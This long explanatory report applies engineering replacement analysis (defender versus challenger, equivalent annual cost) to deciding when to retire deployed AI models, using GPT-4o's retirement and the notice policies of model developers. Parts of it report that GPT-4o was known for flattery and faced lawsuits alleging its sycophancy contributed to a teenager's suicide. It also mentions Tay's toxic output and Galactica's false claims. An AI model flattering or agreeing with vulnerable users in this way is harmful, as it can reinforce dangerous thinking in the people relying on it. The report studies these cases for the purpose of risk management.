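# Using Defender-Challenger Replacement Analysis to Decide When to Retire a Deployed AI Model

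## How engineers decide whether to keep or replace a machine

Replacement analysis is a method in engineering economics for deciding whether and when to replace a piece of equipment. Engineers call the equipment now in service the defender and the best available replacement the challenger. They estimate what the defender will cost to hold and run for another year and what the challenger would cost per year over its life, and they keep the defender as long as it is cheaper. Engineers developed the method for factory machines, and firms and public agencies also use it for trucks and construction equipment.

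Companies that run AI models face a similar decision. A model version is one fixed set of trained weights, released under a name on a particular date. It costs money to run, newer versions keep arriving, and someone eventually has to decide whether to keep the old one. This is hard because the cost of keeping a model includes the harm it may do, and its service record may be too short or patchy to estimate that harm. No published study appears to apply the whole replacement method to retiring a model, although closely related work exists, so some steps have to come from other fields and others have to be worked out afresh. The steps for machines are textbook material, and machines are the right place to learn them because people can look up a machine's resale price and repair bill.

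*The Economic Life of Industrial Equipment* (Preinreich, 1940) credits the core idea to J. S. Taylor, who proposed in 1923 that a machine's economic life is the period that minimizes the unit cost of its product, and to Harold Hotelling, who refined the mathematics in 1925. In 1949, George Terborgh of the Machinery and Allied Products Institute turned replacement decisions into a set of charts and forms. Textbooks still devote a chapter to the subject. *Engineering Economy* (Sullivan, Wicks and Wilck, 2024) applies the analysis to a hospital's emergency power supply.

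### Interest and present value

A dollar today is worth more than a dollar next year, because its owner can invest it in the meantime. At 10% interest, $100 grows to $110 in one year and $121 in two. Run the same arithmetic backwards and $121 due in two years is worth $100 now. That is its present value. To find the present value of any future sum, divide it by (1 + i) once for each year of waiting, where i is the interest rate:

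present value = amount ÷ (1 + i)^n

A firm usually sets i at the return it could earn by investing its money elsewhere. Governments also use discounting. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* recommends that British officials use it to compare social costs and benefits that fall in different years.

Replacement studies need this step because a new machine costs a lot up front and little for a while afterward, while an old one costs little now but more each year. Simply adding up these costs would treat a repair bill due in four years as if it were due today.

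### What belongs in the comparison

The challenger has to be the best replacement available, because the owner learns very little if the defender beats a weak one. Blank and Tarquin's *Engineering Economy* defines the best challenger as the one with the lowest annual cost over some period of years.

Engineers estimate the cost of the do-nothing option, which means leaving the defender in service unchanged, as they do for every other option. *Principles of Engineering Economic Analysis* treats a decision not to invest as, in most cases, a decision to keep using the old asset, with all the costs that follow. It also lists reasons why firms don't examine old equipment, none of which is an estimate of what the machine will cost next year: it still runs, it still makes a profit, change is risky, and writing it off makes the accounts look bad.

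Those costs go beyond fuel and spare parts. *Replacement Analysis*, a Simon Fraser University lecture on the method, also includes the cost of correcting product defects caused by an outdated machine. For the challenger, it adds the costs of installation, debugging and retraining, which purchasing departments tend to forget.

Salvage value is what the owner can recover when the asset leaves service. It is usually the resale price minus preparation costs such as cleaning, repair, crating and shipping.

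A sunk cost is money already spent that no option can recover. A replacement study leaves it out because it is the same whatever the owner does next. Some textbooks use the term more narrowly, for the gap between a machine's market value and its book value, which is the part of the purchase price that the accountants have not yet written off. In an example from *Equipment economics*, part of the Indian online engineering programme NPTEL, a construction firm bought a machine for 4,000,000 rupees. Its book value is now 3,055,000 rupees and its market value is 2,950,000. The study uses the market value and ignores the purchase price, the book value and the 105,000-rupee gap between book and market value. The one exception is that a loss on the sale may reduce the firm's tax bill, and the study counts that reduction as a future cash flow.

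Textbook replacement analysis compares future costs, but many agencies use simpler rules in practice. NCHRP's *Research Approach and Findings*, from a US highway research programme, describes a common rule of thumb under which an agency replaces a vehicle once its cumulative repair bills reach its original price. This rule compares two past costs and ignores future ones. An agency following it could dispose of a truck a month after fitting an expensive new engine, even though the truck may have years of low running costs ahead. Of the 38 state transport departments that answered a survey, five named life-cycle cost analysis as their most important tool for replacement decisions, and most relied on limits for miles or hours, or on rules of thumb. The report attributes the limited use of life-cycle cost analysis to the time and effort it takes to collect complete and accurate data.

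### Charging the defender at its market value

Engineers value the defender at its current market price, rather than treating it as free because the owner has already paid for it or using the figure in the accounts. This is the outsider's viewpoint. Duran's *Replacement and Retention Decisions Basics* describes it as that of an external consultant who owns neither machine but needs the service of one of them, and can buy either the defender at today's market price or the challenger at its price.

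The real owner is in the same position, even if it doesn't feel that way, because turning down the money a buyer would pay for the machine costs as much as paying that amount. Duran gives the example of an agricultural company that bought a rice harvester three years ago for $120,000. Its book value is $80,000, and an appraiser puts its market value at $70,000. The study values the harvester at $70,000 because the $120,000 has already been spent and the $80,000 comes from a depreciation formula rather than a buyer's offer.

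The insider's method follows the cash through the owner's own account and, done correctly, gives the same recommendation as the outsider's method. *Principles of Engineering Economic Analysis* compares a machine that places components on circuit boards, now worth $50,000, with a new one priced at $500,000. The insider's method records nothing for keeping the old machine and $450,000 for replacing it, since selling the old one brings in $50,000. The outsider's method records $50,000 for keeping it and $500,000 for replacing it. The difference is $450,000 in both cases, and both methods favour keeping the old machine, by about $889 a year.

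Mixing the two methods, by charging the defender $50,000 and also subtracting $50,000 from the challenger's price, counts the same money twice. In this example, the error would turn an $889 advantage for keeping the machine into an advantage of more than $14,000 a year for replacing it.

Engineers often make two adjustments. If the defender needs an upgrade to match the challenger's service, they count the upgrade as part of the defender's cost. If a dealer offers more than market value for the old machine in part exchange, they treat the excess as a discount on the new one. For example, if a dealer allows $15,000 for a machine worth $12,000, engineers value the defender at $12,000 and subtract $3,000 from the challenger's price.

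### The cost of one more year

Write V(k) for the machine's market value at the end of year k, so that V(0) is its value today. Write C(k) for the cost of operating it during year k. The marginal cost of keeping the machine through year k, M(k), is

M(k) = V(k−1) × (1 + i) − V(k) + C(k)

The first term is what the owner would have at the end of the year after selling the machine at the start and investing the money. An owner who keeps the machine can still sell it for V(k) at the end of the year, so we subtract that amount. We then add the year's operating cost.

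The same formula is easier to picture as the sum of the operating cost, the resale value lost over the year, and the interest forgone on the money tied up in the machine. *Engineering Economy* (Sullivan, Wicks and Koelling, 2012) sets out its tables this way. In one example, a new $90,000 machine tool costs $35,000 to operate in its first year and loses $15,000 of its value, and the interest forgone at 15% is $13,500, for a total of $63,500. Hotelling's 1925 formula, as Preinreich reports it, contains the same three parts for a machine about to be scrapped, divided by the machine's rate of production.

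The following example uses made-up figures, an interest rate of 10% and no taxes. (Real studies should usually be after tax, since selling a machine can produce a taxable gain or a loss.) The defender is worth $12,000 today. Its first year costs 12,000 × 1.10 − 8,000 + 19,000 = $24,200, and the same calculation gives the cost of each later year.

| Defender: year | Value at start | Value at end | Operating cost | Marginal cost of keeping |
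|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12,000 | $8,000 | $19,000 | $24,200 |
| 2 | $8,000 | $5,000 | $22,500 | $26,300 |
| 3 | $5,000 | $3,000 | $27,000 | $29,500 |

Suppose the accounts still listed this machine at $20,000 and someone used that figure instead of the $12,000. The first year would then seem to cost $33,000. As the next step shows, that is high enough for someone to scrap a serviceable machine.

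### From yearly costs to an economic service life

The challenger costs $50,000. The same formula gives its marginal cost for each year, starting with 50,000 × 1.10 − 35,000 + 10,000 = $30,000 for the first. No single year's cost is representative, because a new machine loses the most value in its first year and needs the most expensive repairs in its last. Engineers therefore convert all the costs into an equal amount for each year, called the equivalent annual cost.

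The idea is the same as a loan with level payments. A loan of $1,000 at 10% over ten years takes ten annual payments of about $163, so a cost of $1,000 today is equivalent to $163 a year for ten years. The multiplier that does the conversion is the capital recovery factor:

capital recovery factor = i(1 + i)^n ÷ ((1 + i)^n − 1)

Engineers calculate the equivalent annual cost of holding the challenger for n years by adding up the present values of each year's marginal cost and multiplying the total by the factor for n years. For two years, the first year's $30,000 has a present value of 30,000 ÷ 1.10 = $27,273, and the second year's $25,500 has a present value of 25,500 ÷ 1.21 = $21,074. Multiplying their total, $48,347, by the two-year factor of 0.5762 gives $27,857 a year. For four years, the present values add up to $84,376 and the factor is 0.3155, which gives $26,618 a year.

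| Challenger: year | Value at end | Operating cost | Marginal cost | Equivalent annual cost if sold at end of this year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $35,000 | $10,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| 2 | $25,000 | $12,000 | $25,500 | $27,857 |
| 3 | $18,000 | $15,000 | $24,500 | $26,843 |
| 4 | $13,000 | $19,000 | $25,800 | $26,618 |
| 5 | $9,000 | $24,000 | $29,300 | $27,057 |

The economic service life is the length of service with the lowest equivalent annual cost, which here is four years. Keeping the machine longer spreads the purchase price over more years but also adds later, more expensive years. The marginal cost of year four is $25,800, less than the three-year average of $26,843, so including it lowers the average. Year five costs $29,300, which raises the average again.

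The curve is quite flat near its minimum. Selling the machine after three years instead of four costs only $225 a year more, so an owner who misjudges the service life by a year loses very little. The minimum cost itself matters far more, because the defender is worth keeping only if it costs less than $26,618 a year.

The decision to replace a machine has little to do with when it breaks. Simon Fraser University points out that a 1957 Chevy will still run today if its owner spends enough time and money on it. A machine's physical life is how long it can run, and its economic life is never longer than that. In some cases, engineers can find the economic life without calculation. Maddah (2020), in *Replacement and Retention Decisions*, notes that if operating costs are the same every year, the owner should keep the machine as long as possible. If operating costs rise and the resale value never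 changes, the cheapest life is one year.

### When marginal costs rise every year

When a defender's marginal cost rises every year, engineers keep it as long as its marginal cost for the coming year is below the challenger's lowest equivalent annual cost. They replace it at the start of the first year in which its marginal cost would be higher.

In the example, the threshold is $26,618. Keeping the defender would cost $24,200 next year and $26,300 the year after, both below the threshold, but $29,500 in the third year. The owner should therefore plan to keep the machine for two more years and then buy the challenger.

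The comparison uses the challenger's equivalent annual cost of $26,618, rather than its first-year cost of $30,000, because the owner will face that expensive first year whenever they buy the challenger. Waiting a year delays all of the challenger's costs by a year, which saves the owner one year's equivalent annual cost.

A more tempting mistake is to compare the defender's average cost with the challenger's. The defender's equivalent annual cost is $24,200 if it stays for one year, $25,200 for two and $26,499 for three. The three-year figure is still below the challenger's $26,618, so the averages seem to favour keeping the machine for all three years. But the average is that low only because the first two years cost less. In the third year the owner would pay $29,500 for a service that the challenger supplies at $26,618. The timing rule in Maddah's lecture notes has the owner wait until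 the defender's average passes the challenger's, which on these figures means keeping the machine a year too long.

*Defender vs. Challenger Analysis* (Buescher, 1995) compared twelve old moulding and core machines, worth $915,000, at an Esco Corporation steel foundry with two automated machines that would cost $1.92 million installed and need 30 fewer operators. At the company's 20% rate of return, the lowest average annual cost was $455,661 for the old machines, if kept for three more years, and $485,231 for the new ones, if kept for eight. Keeping the old machines for a fourth year would still leave their average below that of the new ones, but the fourth year alone would cost $566,378, so Buescher recommended replacing them after year three.

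That study also tested how much the answer depended on the price of natural gas, which the old process used heavily. If prices rose only slightly, it was best to keep the old machines for four years instead of three. If prices rose steeply, the best time to replace them was still three years, although the best life for the new machines fell from eight years to six. The replacement decision was fairly robust, since it moved by only one year across this range of fuel prices.

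### When they do not

A machine's yearly cost doesn't always rise steadily. When an overhaul is due, or the resale value is about to drop sharply and then level off, next year can be very expensive even though the years after it are not. An owner who applied the simple rule would sell the machine because of that one year.

Simon Fraser University gives the rule for these cases. If keeping the defender for the coming year would cost more than the challenger's lowest equivalent annual cost, engineers don't replace it yet. They first calculate the defender's equivalent annual cost over the next two years, then three, and so on to the end of its physical life. They replace it now only if every one of these figures is above the challenger's.

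Duran gives an example where this changes the answer. An electronics firm owns an assembly machine that is now worth $15,000, and new industry standards require a $16,000 upgrade this year. The challenger costs $50,000, and its equivalent annual cost is lowest, at $19,123, if the firm keeps it for four years. Keeping the old machine for one year would cost $24,500, so under the simple rule the firm would replace it at once. But the old machine averages $18,357 a year over two years and $17,306 over three, both less than the challenger, so the firm should pay for the upgrade and keep it.

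Both rules come out of a single sum, which restates the textbook method in present values. Call the challenger's lowest equivalent annual cost A. An owner who replaces today pays A every year from now on. An owner who waits n years pays M(1), M(2) and so on up to M(n), and then A every year after that. The two differ only in the first n years, so the present value of what waiting saves is

saving from keeping n years = sum, for k = 1 to n, of (A − M(k)) ÷ (1 + i)^k

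The owner picks the n that makes this largest, or replaces now if no n makes it positive. In the worked example, keeping the defender for one year saves $2,198, two years saves $2,461 and three years saves only $296. Keeping it for three years is still slightly better than replacing it today, as the averages showed, but much worse than keeping it for two. For the electronics firm, one year loses $4,888, two years saves $1,329 and three years saves $4,517.

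An owner who plans to keep a machine for three years can still replace it sooner. Under Duran's procedure, the owner checks the estimates every year and redoes the study whenever they have changed. When the electronics firm checks a year later, the machine is still worth $12,000, as expected, but the firm now thinks it will sell for $2,000 in a year and nothing after that, and maintenance has become more expensive. The new equivalent annual costs are $23,200 for one more year and $20,818 for two. Both exceed $19,123, so the firm replaces the machine now. The firm leaves the $16,000 upgrade, barely a year old, out of the second study because that money is a sunk cost, though a manager who approved the upgrade may find this hard to accept.

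Engineers can also calculate how high the defender's market value would have to be for replacement to become the better choice. In the first of the firm's two studies, that value was $22,341. Keeping the machine for three years was cheaper at any market value below that, so the $15,000 estimate could have been more than $7,000 too low without changing the decision.

### What both rules assume

The comparison with A assumes that the owner will need the service indefinitely and that the same challenger will be available at the same cost, now and at every later replacement. Without these assumptions, there is no steady stream of A dollars a year to compare the defender with. Both are rough approximations for machine tools and even rougher ones for AI models.

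The best time to replace a machine can depend heavily on how long the owner needs its service. Preinreich worked through the case of a machine whose output falls a little each year while its expenses rise. Its most profitable life is 14.66 years if it will never be replaced, 11.69 years if one successor will follow, and 7.65 years if it belongs to an endless chain of replacements. Keeping a machine longer delays the profits of every machine after it, so the more successors there will be, the sooner it should be replaced. Taylor's minimum-cost rule gives 9.5 years for the same machine, which matches none of these results. Preinreich showed that Taylor's rule agrees with the endless chain when an old machine produces as much as a new one. The textbook rules also assume this.

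When a service is needed only until a known date, engineers set a study period and compare complete plans for covering it. Duran compares two plans for O'Hare Airport in Chicago: keeping its present fire truck and buying a second, or buying a single truck of double capacity. Over nine years at 12% interest, the two trucks cost $46,539 a year and the single truck costs $36,873. Over twelve years the figures are $42,498 and $32,386, but the present truck will last only nine. The twelve-year comparison therefore depends on the airport being able to buy the same service for the last three years at the old truck's annual cost, which engineers should check.

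Sometimes the owner doesn't plan to replace the machine, so there is no challenger to set a threshold, and the test is whether the machine still earns more than it costs to keep. Sullivan and colleagues describe a lathe worth $60,000 that will bring in $50,000 next year, then $40,000, $15,000 and $10,000, while its resale value falls to $35,000, $20,000, $15,000 and $5,000. At a 12% discount rate, the present value of keeping it, minus the $60,000 the owner could get by selling it now, is highest, at about $37,900, if the owner keeps it for three years. A fourth year would lower that to about $36,700, so the owner should retire the lathe after the third year even though it is still making money.

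The basic rule assumes that future challengers will be the same as today's, which Jones (1982), in *After-Tax Equipment Replacement Analysis with Technology Change*, called quite unrealistic. When technology is changing quickly, the rule leaves out the value of waiting, and a forecast of a better machine can reverse a decision. In an example from *Principles of Engineering Economic Analysis*, a firm that looks five years ahead should replace its filter press, for a gain of about $429 a year. If the firm instead looks ten years ahead and expects a new press bought in five years to be cheaper and hold its value better, keeping the old press is better by about $83 a year.

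Future machines are hard to include in the calculation because the best life of each machine depends on the best life of its successor, without end. Preinreich wrote down the full equations and then called the result a *reductio ad absurdum*, since nobody can predict how machines not yet invented will behave. Terborgh, who spoke of "forecasting ghosts", used a method that was cruder than the full theory but much more usable. He looked one year ahead and added to the challenger's cost a charge for buying now and so missing the improved model that he assumed would appear in a year.

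These methods barely account for risk. The basic formulas use a single figure for each year's cost and treat it as known. Penn State's *General Replacement Philosophy* observes that the old asset usually carries less risk than the new one because it is already in place. That seems fair for a lathe, since ten years of repair bills are good evidence about the eleventh year's, while the buyer has only the manufacturer's claims about the new machine.

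## Listing the options before a model is retired

A replacement study for an AI model has to start by settling who decides when to replace it. The owner of a lathe can decide alone when to sell it, but several companies usually control different parts of a model's service.

### Who decides

The developer has the most control. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, hold the weights of their models and run them on their own services, so they can add safeguards, cut off some users, set a retirement date or bring an old model back.

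Cloud platforms may set different retirement dates for the same model. The dates in Anthropic's *Model deprecations* apply only to platforms that Anthropic operates. Amazon sets its own dates for Bedrock, as Google does for the service it manages. Microsoft also sets its own dates for OpenAI's models. According to a support answer on Microsoft Learn, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was due to leave Azure's standard deployments on March 31, 2026 and its other deployment types on October 1. OpenAI plans to serve the same weights until January 14, 2027.

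An organization that only uses the model has no say over any of them. If it does nothing, its requests to the model fail from the day of retirement and its application stops working. It can move to the developer's recommended replacement, go to another supplier, or drop the feature. OpenAI also offers some customers dedicated capacity, which lets them keep using a model after its shutdown date.

Switching models is hardest for customers who have fine-tuned one (trained it further for their own purpose), because OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned versions along with the original. In the forum thread *Deprecation notice* (2026), which followed an OpenAI email about a large batch of retirements, one developer pleaded for the fine-tuned models that many customers had spent a lot of time adjusting. Another expected to switch to Mistral, Chinese or open-source models. A developer that lists "replace"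 as an option shouldn't assume all its customers will take the replacement.

### From active to retired

Anthropic describes four stages in a model's life. An active model has full support, while a legacy model gets no more updates. A deprecated model still works, but Anthropic has named a replacement and normally a retirement date. Requests to a retired model fail. OpenAI now labels models as active, deprecated or shutdown.

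Deprecation is only an announcement, so a deprecated model costs as much to run as before, and can do as much harm, for as long as people keep using it. For example, Anthropic deprecated Claude Mythos Preview on June 9, 2026 and has not yet announced a retirement date.

A developer can retire a model from a chat product and still offer it to programmers, because the two services work differently. In a chat product, the developer chooses which models appear on the menu and can move a conversation to a newer one automatically. Users may dislike the newer model, but nothing breaks. Programmers use a model through an application programming interface (API), and their software specifies a version by name. If the developer withdraws that version, the software fails until someone changes it.

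It makes sense to treat each service that uses a model as a separate defender, with its own users, running costs and harm rate. The best retirement date may differ between the chat product and the API. Textbooks on machine replacement don't need this distinction, since a machine such as a lathe is used in one workshop.

### The full list

Textbooks on machine replacement supply three of the options below: do nothing, replace, and retire without replacement. Restricting access comes from work on responding to AI incidents. A developer can also restore an earlier version of a model if it has kept the weights. This option rarely arises for machines, because an owner who has sold a lathe usually can't get it back.

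| Option | What the developer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Leaves the model in service unchanged | Claude Haiku 4.5, still active after October 15, 2026, the earliest date on which Anthropic might have retired it |
| Keep with safeguards or restricted access | Filters outputs, limits use or narrows the group of users | GPT-4o in ChatGPT, for paying users only, from August 2025 |
| Replace | Retires the model and directs users to a challenger | Claude Sonnet 4.5, with Sonnet 5.5 as the recommended replacement |
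| Retire without replacement | Ends the service | Sora 2, OpenAI's video model |
| Restore an earlier version | Brings back a model that it had retired | GPT-4o in ChatGPT, August 2025 |

The second row covers a wide range of measures. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) list what a developer can do when a model turns out to be dangerous after release. The developer can block particular users or everyone not on an approved list, cap hourly requests, reduce how much text the model can take into account, or reset long sessions. It can also filter outputs, try to train out a dangerous capability, forbid high-stakes uses, or stop the model from operating other software. Shutdown comes last on their list, and they expect developers to combine the measures to suit the threat.

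Two invented cases show how a developer might choose among the options. In the first, a developer raises the hourly limit on prompts, and people then use its model to run a campaign to destabilize a small country's government. The developer restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services. In the second, attackers get past a model's filters faster than the developer can repair them. The developer considers keeping approved customers connected, but the attackers could break into those accounts too, so it withdraws the model completely and restores it after repairs and testing.

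A model is easiest to shut down when it is new. O'Brien and colleagues mention that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and that Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days because it generated false information. Hardly anyone depended on either model. A model that has been in service for two years may be part of hundreds of products, and in some industries a sudden shutdown could lead to deaths. O'Brien and colleagues therefore want developers to arrange fallbacks in advance, such as less capable systems or human operators.

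Retirement without replacement belongs on the list even when a challenger exists, because the service itself may no longer be worth its cost. In March 2026 OpenAI gave six months' notice that it would remove Sora 2 from its API, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists no recommended replacement.

### Costing the do-nothing option

Leaving a model alone has a cost, even though it takes no meeting or announcement, because the old model occupies computing hardware that could run a newer one. Anthropic gives this as its reason for retiring models. That hardware is much like the money tied up in an old machine. Any harm the model does also continues, and should be counted against keeping it.

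Suppose a model costs $4 million a year to run and causes expected harm worth $6 million, so doing nothing costs $10 million a year. New safeguards would cost $1 million and cut the expected harm to $2 million, for a total of $7 million. A challenger would cost $8 million, including its own expected harm and the cost of switching. The developer should keep the model and add the safeguards.

A study can have flawless arithmetic and still favor the wrong option if it leaves out an option or a cost. If it omits safeguards, the challenger costs $2 million less than doing nothing, and the developer replaces a model that it could have repaired for less. If it leaves out the harm from doing nothing, that option appears to have only its $4 million running cost and looks like the cheapest by far, although it is really the most expensive of the three.

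Each option should also include a date, because replacing a model next month is a different plan from replacing it next year, or from restricting it now and replacing it in six months. A developer that considers only immediate replacement may have to change its plan publicly, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT. Many users were angry, and some had become attached to GPT-4o, which had a reputation for flattery. OpenAI then brought it back for paying subscribers, as The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) recounts. OpenAI (2026) later attributed the reversal to subscribers who wanted more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to other models, and who preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

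Giving subscribers notice would have addressed the first of those complaints from the start. OpenAI also had some warning that people might mourn a model. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes a mock funeral for Anthropic's Claude 3 models that about 200 people attended in San Francisco on August 2.

The first prominent lawsuit came later that month, when the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide in April, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for wrongful death. They contend that GPT-4o's humanlike manner and its sycophancy, or tendency to flatter and agree, led to their son's death (Fortune, 2025). On November 6, lawyers filed seven more suits in California on behalf of six adults and one teenager, alleging that OpenAI knowingly released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic (Fortune,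 2025). OpenAI had by then restored the model and was still offering it.

Later in November, OpenAI gave three months' notice that it would remove one GPT-4o version, chatgpt-4o-latest, from the API. Other versions of GPT-4o stayed available through the API, although VentureBeat reported the removal as the end of API access to the model.

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* that it would retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini from ChatGPT on February 13. It reported that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Business and education customers could keep GPT-4o until April 3 inside Custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for particular jobs, and the API didn't change.

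The 0.1% figure is less informative than it looks. OpenAI had restored the model only for paying subscribers, so if "users" means everyone on ChatGPT, the share among people who could choose the model was higher. The figure also doesn't measure how much each person used it. Someone who talks to a model for hours adds more exposure than someone who asks it one question, and the Raine suit concerns an exchange that lasted for months.

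The lawsuits continued after the model left ChatGPT. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (June 2026) concerns Alice Carrier's conversations with GPT-4o. The group's *Enneking v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman* describes a coordinated proceeding in the California state courts.

OpenAI meanwhile wound down the API versions in stages. In April it gave six months' notice that the original May 2024 version would shut down on October 23. On October 14 it announced that the two remaining main versions would shut down on January 14, 2027, along with GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. The recommended replacement for all of them is GPT-6 Luna. The January date still stood on December 4, when Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026) listed it.

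### Stated and inferred reasons

OpenAI gave three reasons for the February retirement: newer models now had the qualities GPT-4o's users had asked for, hardly anyone still chose GPT-4o, and retiring it would let the company concentrate on the models most people use. For the API retirements it announced in April, the company said it wanted to improve reliability and make it simpler to choose a model, but none of the reasons for either decision was about safety.

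Others connected the retirement with the lawsuits. Futurism, reporting the January announcement, pointed out that nearly a dozen lawsuits centred on GPT-4o. The connection is plausible, because a company facing claims over a product has obvious motives both to withdraw it and to avoid citing safety as the reason.

The timing doesn't show whether the lawsuits influenced the decision. OpenAI kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for more than five months after the Raine suit, and it retired three other models on the same day. It also left GPT-4o in the API, where other companies could still build chatbots with it. These facts are consistent with a routine retirement of old models, but also with OpenAI mainly wanting GPT-4o out of its own consumer product. Anyone using GPT-4o as a precedent should record OpenAI's stated reasons and treat the lawsuits as a possible further reason.

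The difference matters for a replacement study. If low use was the reason, the case is evidence of what it costs to serve a model that few people want. If harm was the reason, the case might show how much expected harm a developer will tolerate before acting, but the public evidence doesn't support using it that way.

### How notice periods limit the choice

Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, and lately it has stayed close to that minimum. On November 23, 2026, it announced that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5 in exactly 60 days. It also publishes the earliest date on which it might retire each active model.

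OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models and at least three months' notice for specialized variants, such as those for coding or deep research. Preview models may get as little as two weeks. OpenAI reserves the right to retire models sooner for safety or compliance reasons.

Under these rules, a developer that decides today to retire a model will normally run it for months more. A model that handles a million conversations a day will handle another 60 million during 60 days' notice, or about 180 million during six months. Restrictions can prevent harm in those conversations, which take place before the model is replaced, because a developer can usually impose them at once. A developer worried about harm should therefore consider restricting the model during the notice period as well as replacing it at the end. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that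 contracts with customers allow for such restrictions in advance.

OpenAI's final notice for GPT-4o ran three months, from October 14 to January 14, which is shorter than its own rule requires. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) noted the shortfall and that OpenAI's entry didn't explain it. OpenAI doesn't appear to have explained it elsewhere.

An earlier version of OpenAI's *Deprecations*, whose newest entry dates from November 2025, has no minimum notice period. OpenAI had published the six-month minimum by August 2026, so the rule wasn't too new to apply. OpenAI also hadn't shortened notice for every model, since it gave GPT-5.1 a full six months on October 1. Three months would be enough for a specialized variant, but GPT-4o doesn't resemble OpenAI's examples of one, and its original version had received six months' notice.

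That leaves the exception for safety or compliance. OpenAI hasn't said that it used the exception, and it gave the same three months' notice for GPT-4.1 and two smaller models, so a concern about GPT-4o alone wouldn't explain the notice. As OpenAI words it, the exception wouldn't cover a notice given because of cost or computing capacity. The reason is unknown, and customers would be wise to test a replacement before any notice arrives.

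Some customers may not notice at all. Digital Matters warned that website plug-ins set up in 2024 or 2025 may still call one of these models through a setting saved in a database, where a search of the site's code won't find it.

### When the developer can't keep the model, or can't withdraw it

Some risks should rule out options before anyone compares costs. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) adapts it for developers of large models. Where severe harm is already occurring, or catastrophic risk is present, NIST recommends that deployment "cease in a safe manner until risks can be sufficiently managed". The word "until" means the model could be restored later. NIST also wants organizations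 to have mechanisms ready to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system that doesn't perform as intended, and to assign responsibility for using them.

A regulator may be able to force the provider to act. Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can request that the provider of a general-purpose AI model restrict, withdraw or recall it, and can fine a provider that doesn't comply. Article 79 gives national authorities similar powers over AI systems that present a risk. Once such a measure applies, doing nothing is no longer a lawful option in the EU, regardless of its cost.

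If a developer has published a model's weights, anyone may have a copy and run it on their own computers. The developer can stop hosting the model and publish a better one, but it can't retire the copies. O'Brien and colleagues exclude such models from their framework because the restrictions they describe would be largely unenforceable. Before publishing weights, a developer therefore has to consider every later decision that publishing would rule out.

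Some of GPT-4o's supporters want OpenAI to make that decision. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), reports that on October 7, 2026, a campaigner using the name BlueBeba proposed that OpenAI publish GPT-4o's weights as an archive, without the training data or methods. BlueBeba complained that OpenAI considers the model obsolete but still valuable enough to lock away forever. Publishing the weights would let supporters keep the model without OpenAI having to serve it. But if one of the lawsuits later showed that GPT-4o was as dangerous as the plaintiffs allege, OpenAI could not withdraw it.

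## Counting the costs of keeping and replacing a model

After listing its options, a developer has to estimate the cost of each one. The entries are the same as for a machine: the cost of holding and running the old asset, the cost of installing a new one, and the old one's remaining value when it leaves service. Textbooks don't explain how to estimate these for an AI model, so the evidence has to come from studies of data centres, software projects and user protests. The dollar examples below use made-up figures and treat expected harm as known, although in practice it is the hardest figure to estimate.

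### Training costs

A developer choosing between two finished models has already paid to train both and can't recover that money either way, so the study leaves out both training costs. The price of a new lathe would count, because the buyer hasn't paid it yet and can still decide not to.

The cost of training does count when the challenger doesn't exist yet. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on November 30, 2026, that the company had put off pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first main stage of building a model. Until it begins, Anthropic can still save the money, so a study with this model as the challenger would have to include the cost of training. A study done halfway through training would include only the money still to be spent.

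Even then, the cost of training the new model matters only if keeping the old model would make the new one unnecessary. A developer that will train its next model anyway, to keep up with competitors, pays that cost whether it keeps or retires the old one.

Unlike the developer, a customer hasn't yet paid for the new model's training. If the developer prices the model to recover that cost, the customer should count the full price.

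### Computing capacity

The cost of keeping the old model should include the value of the best other use of every processor reserved for it. The rental price is a reasonable first estimate of that value. If the developer is so short of hardware that it turns customers away, the profit lost on those customers is a better estimate. This cost applies even if the developer bought the processors years ago. A model that ties up 150 processors that would each rent for $3 an hour costs about $3.9 million a year to keep.

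Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published in November 2025, states that the cost and complexity of keeping models publicly available grow roughly linearly with the number of models. On that account, a model still costs a substantial amount to serve after most of its users leave. If the $3.9 million stayed the same while the model's users fell from a million to 20,000, the cost per user would rise from about $4 to about $195.

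Much of the reserved hardware may be idle. *ModelLess* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied about 1,000 little-used model services at the Chinese company Ant Group. Together they held about 4,000 processors, of which about 3,000 belonged to services with no real traffic. The platform kept those services running for later tests and in case it had to go back to an earlier version. *C2CServe* (2026) reports a similar pattern in three weeks of Alibaba records covering 89 models, where the median active model was idle for 96% of the hours observed.

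The Ant Group team built a system that suspends an idle model and lends its processors to other work. One large model resumed in about four seconds, compared with more than four minutes for a full restart. The team calculated that the platform could lend out about 38% of the time on the 1,100 processors that did have traffic. This is an upper limit because it assumes other work is always waiting. A developer that lent out that much would cut the $3.9 million cost above to about $2.4 million, but users would sometimes wait several seconds longer for a first answer.

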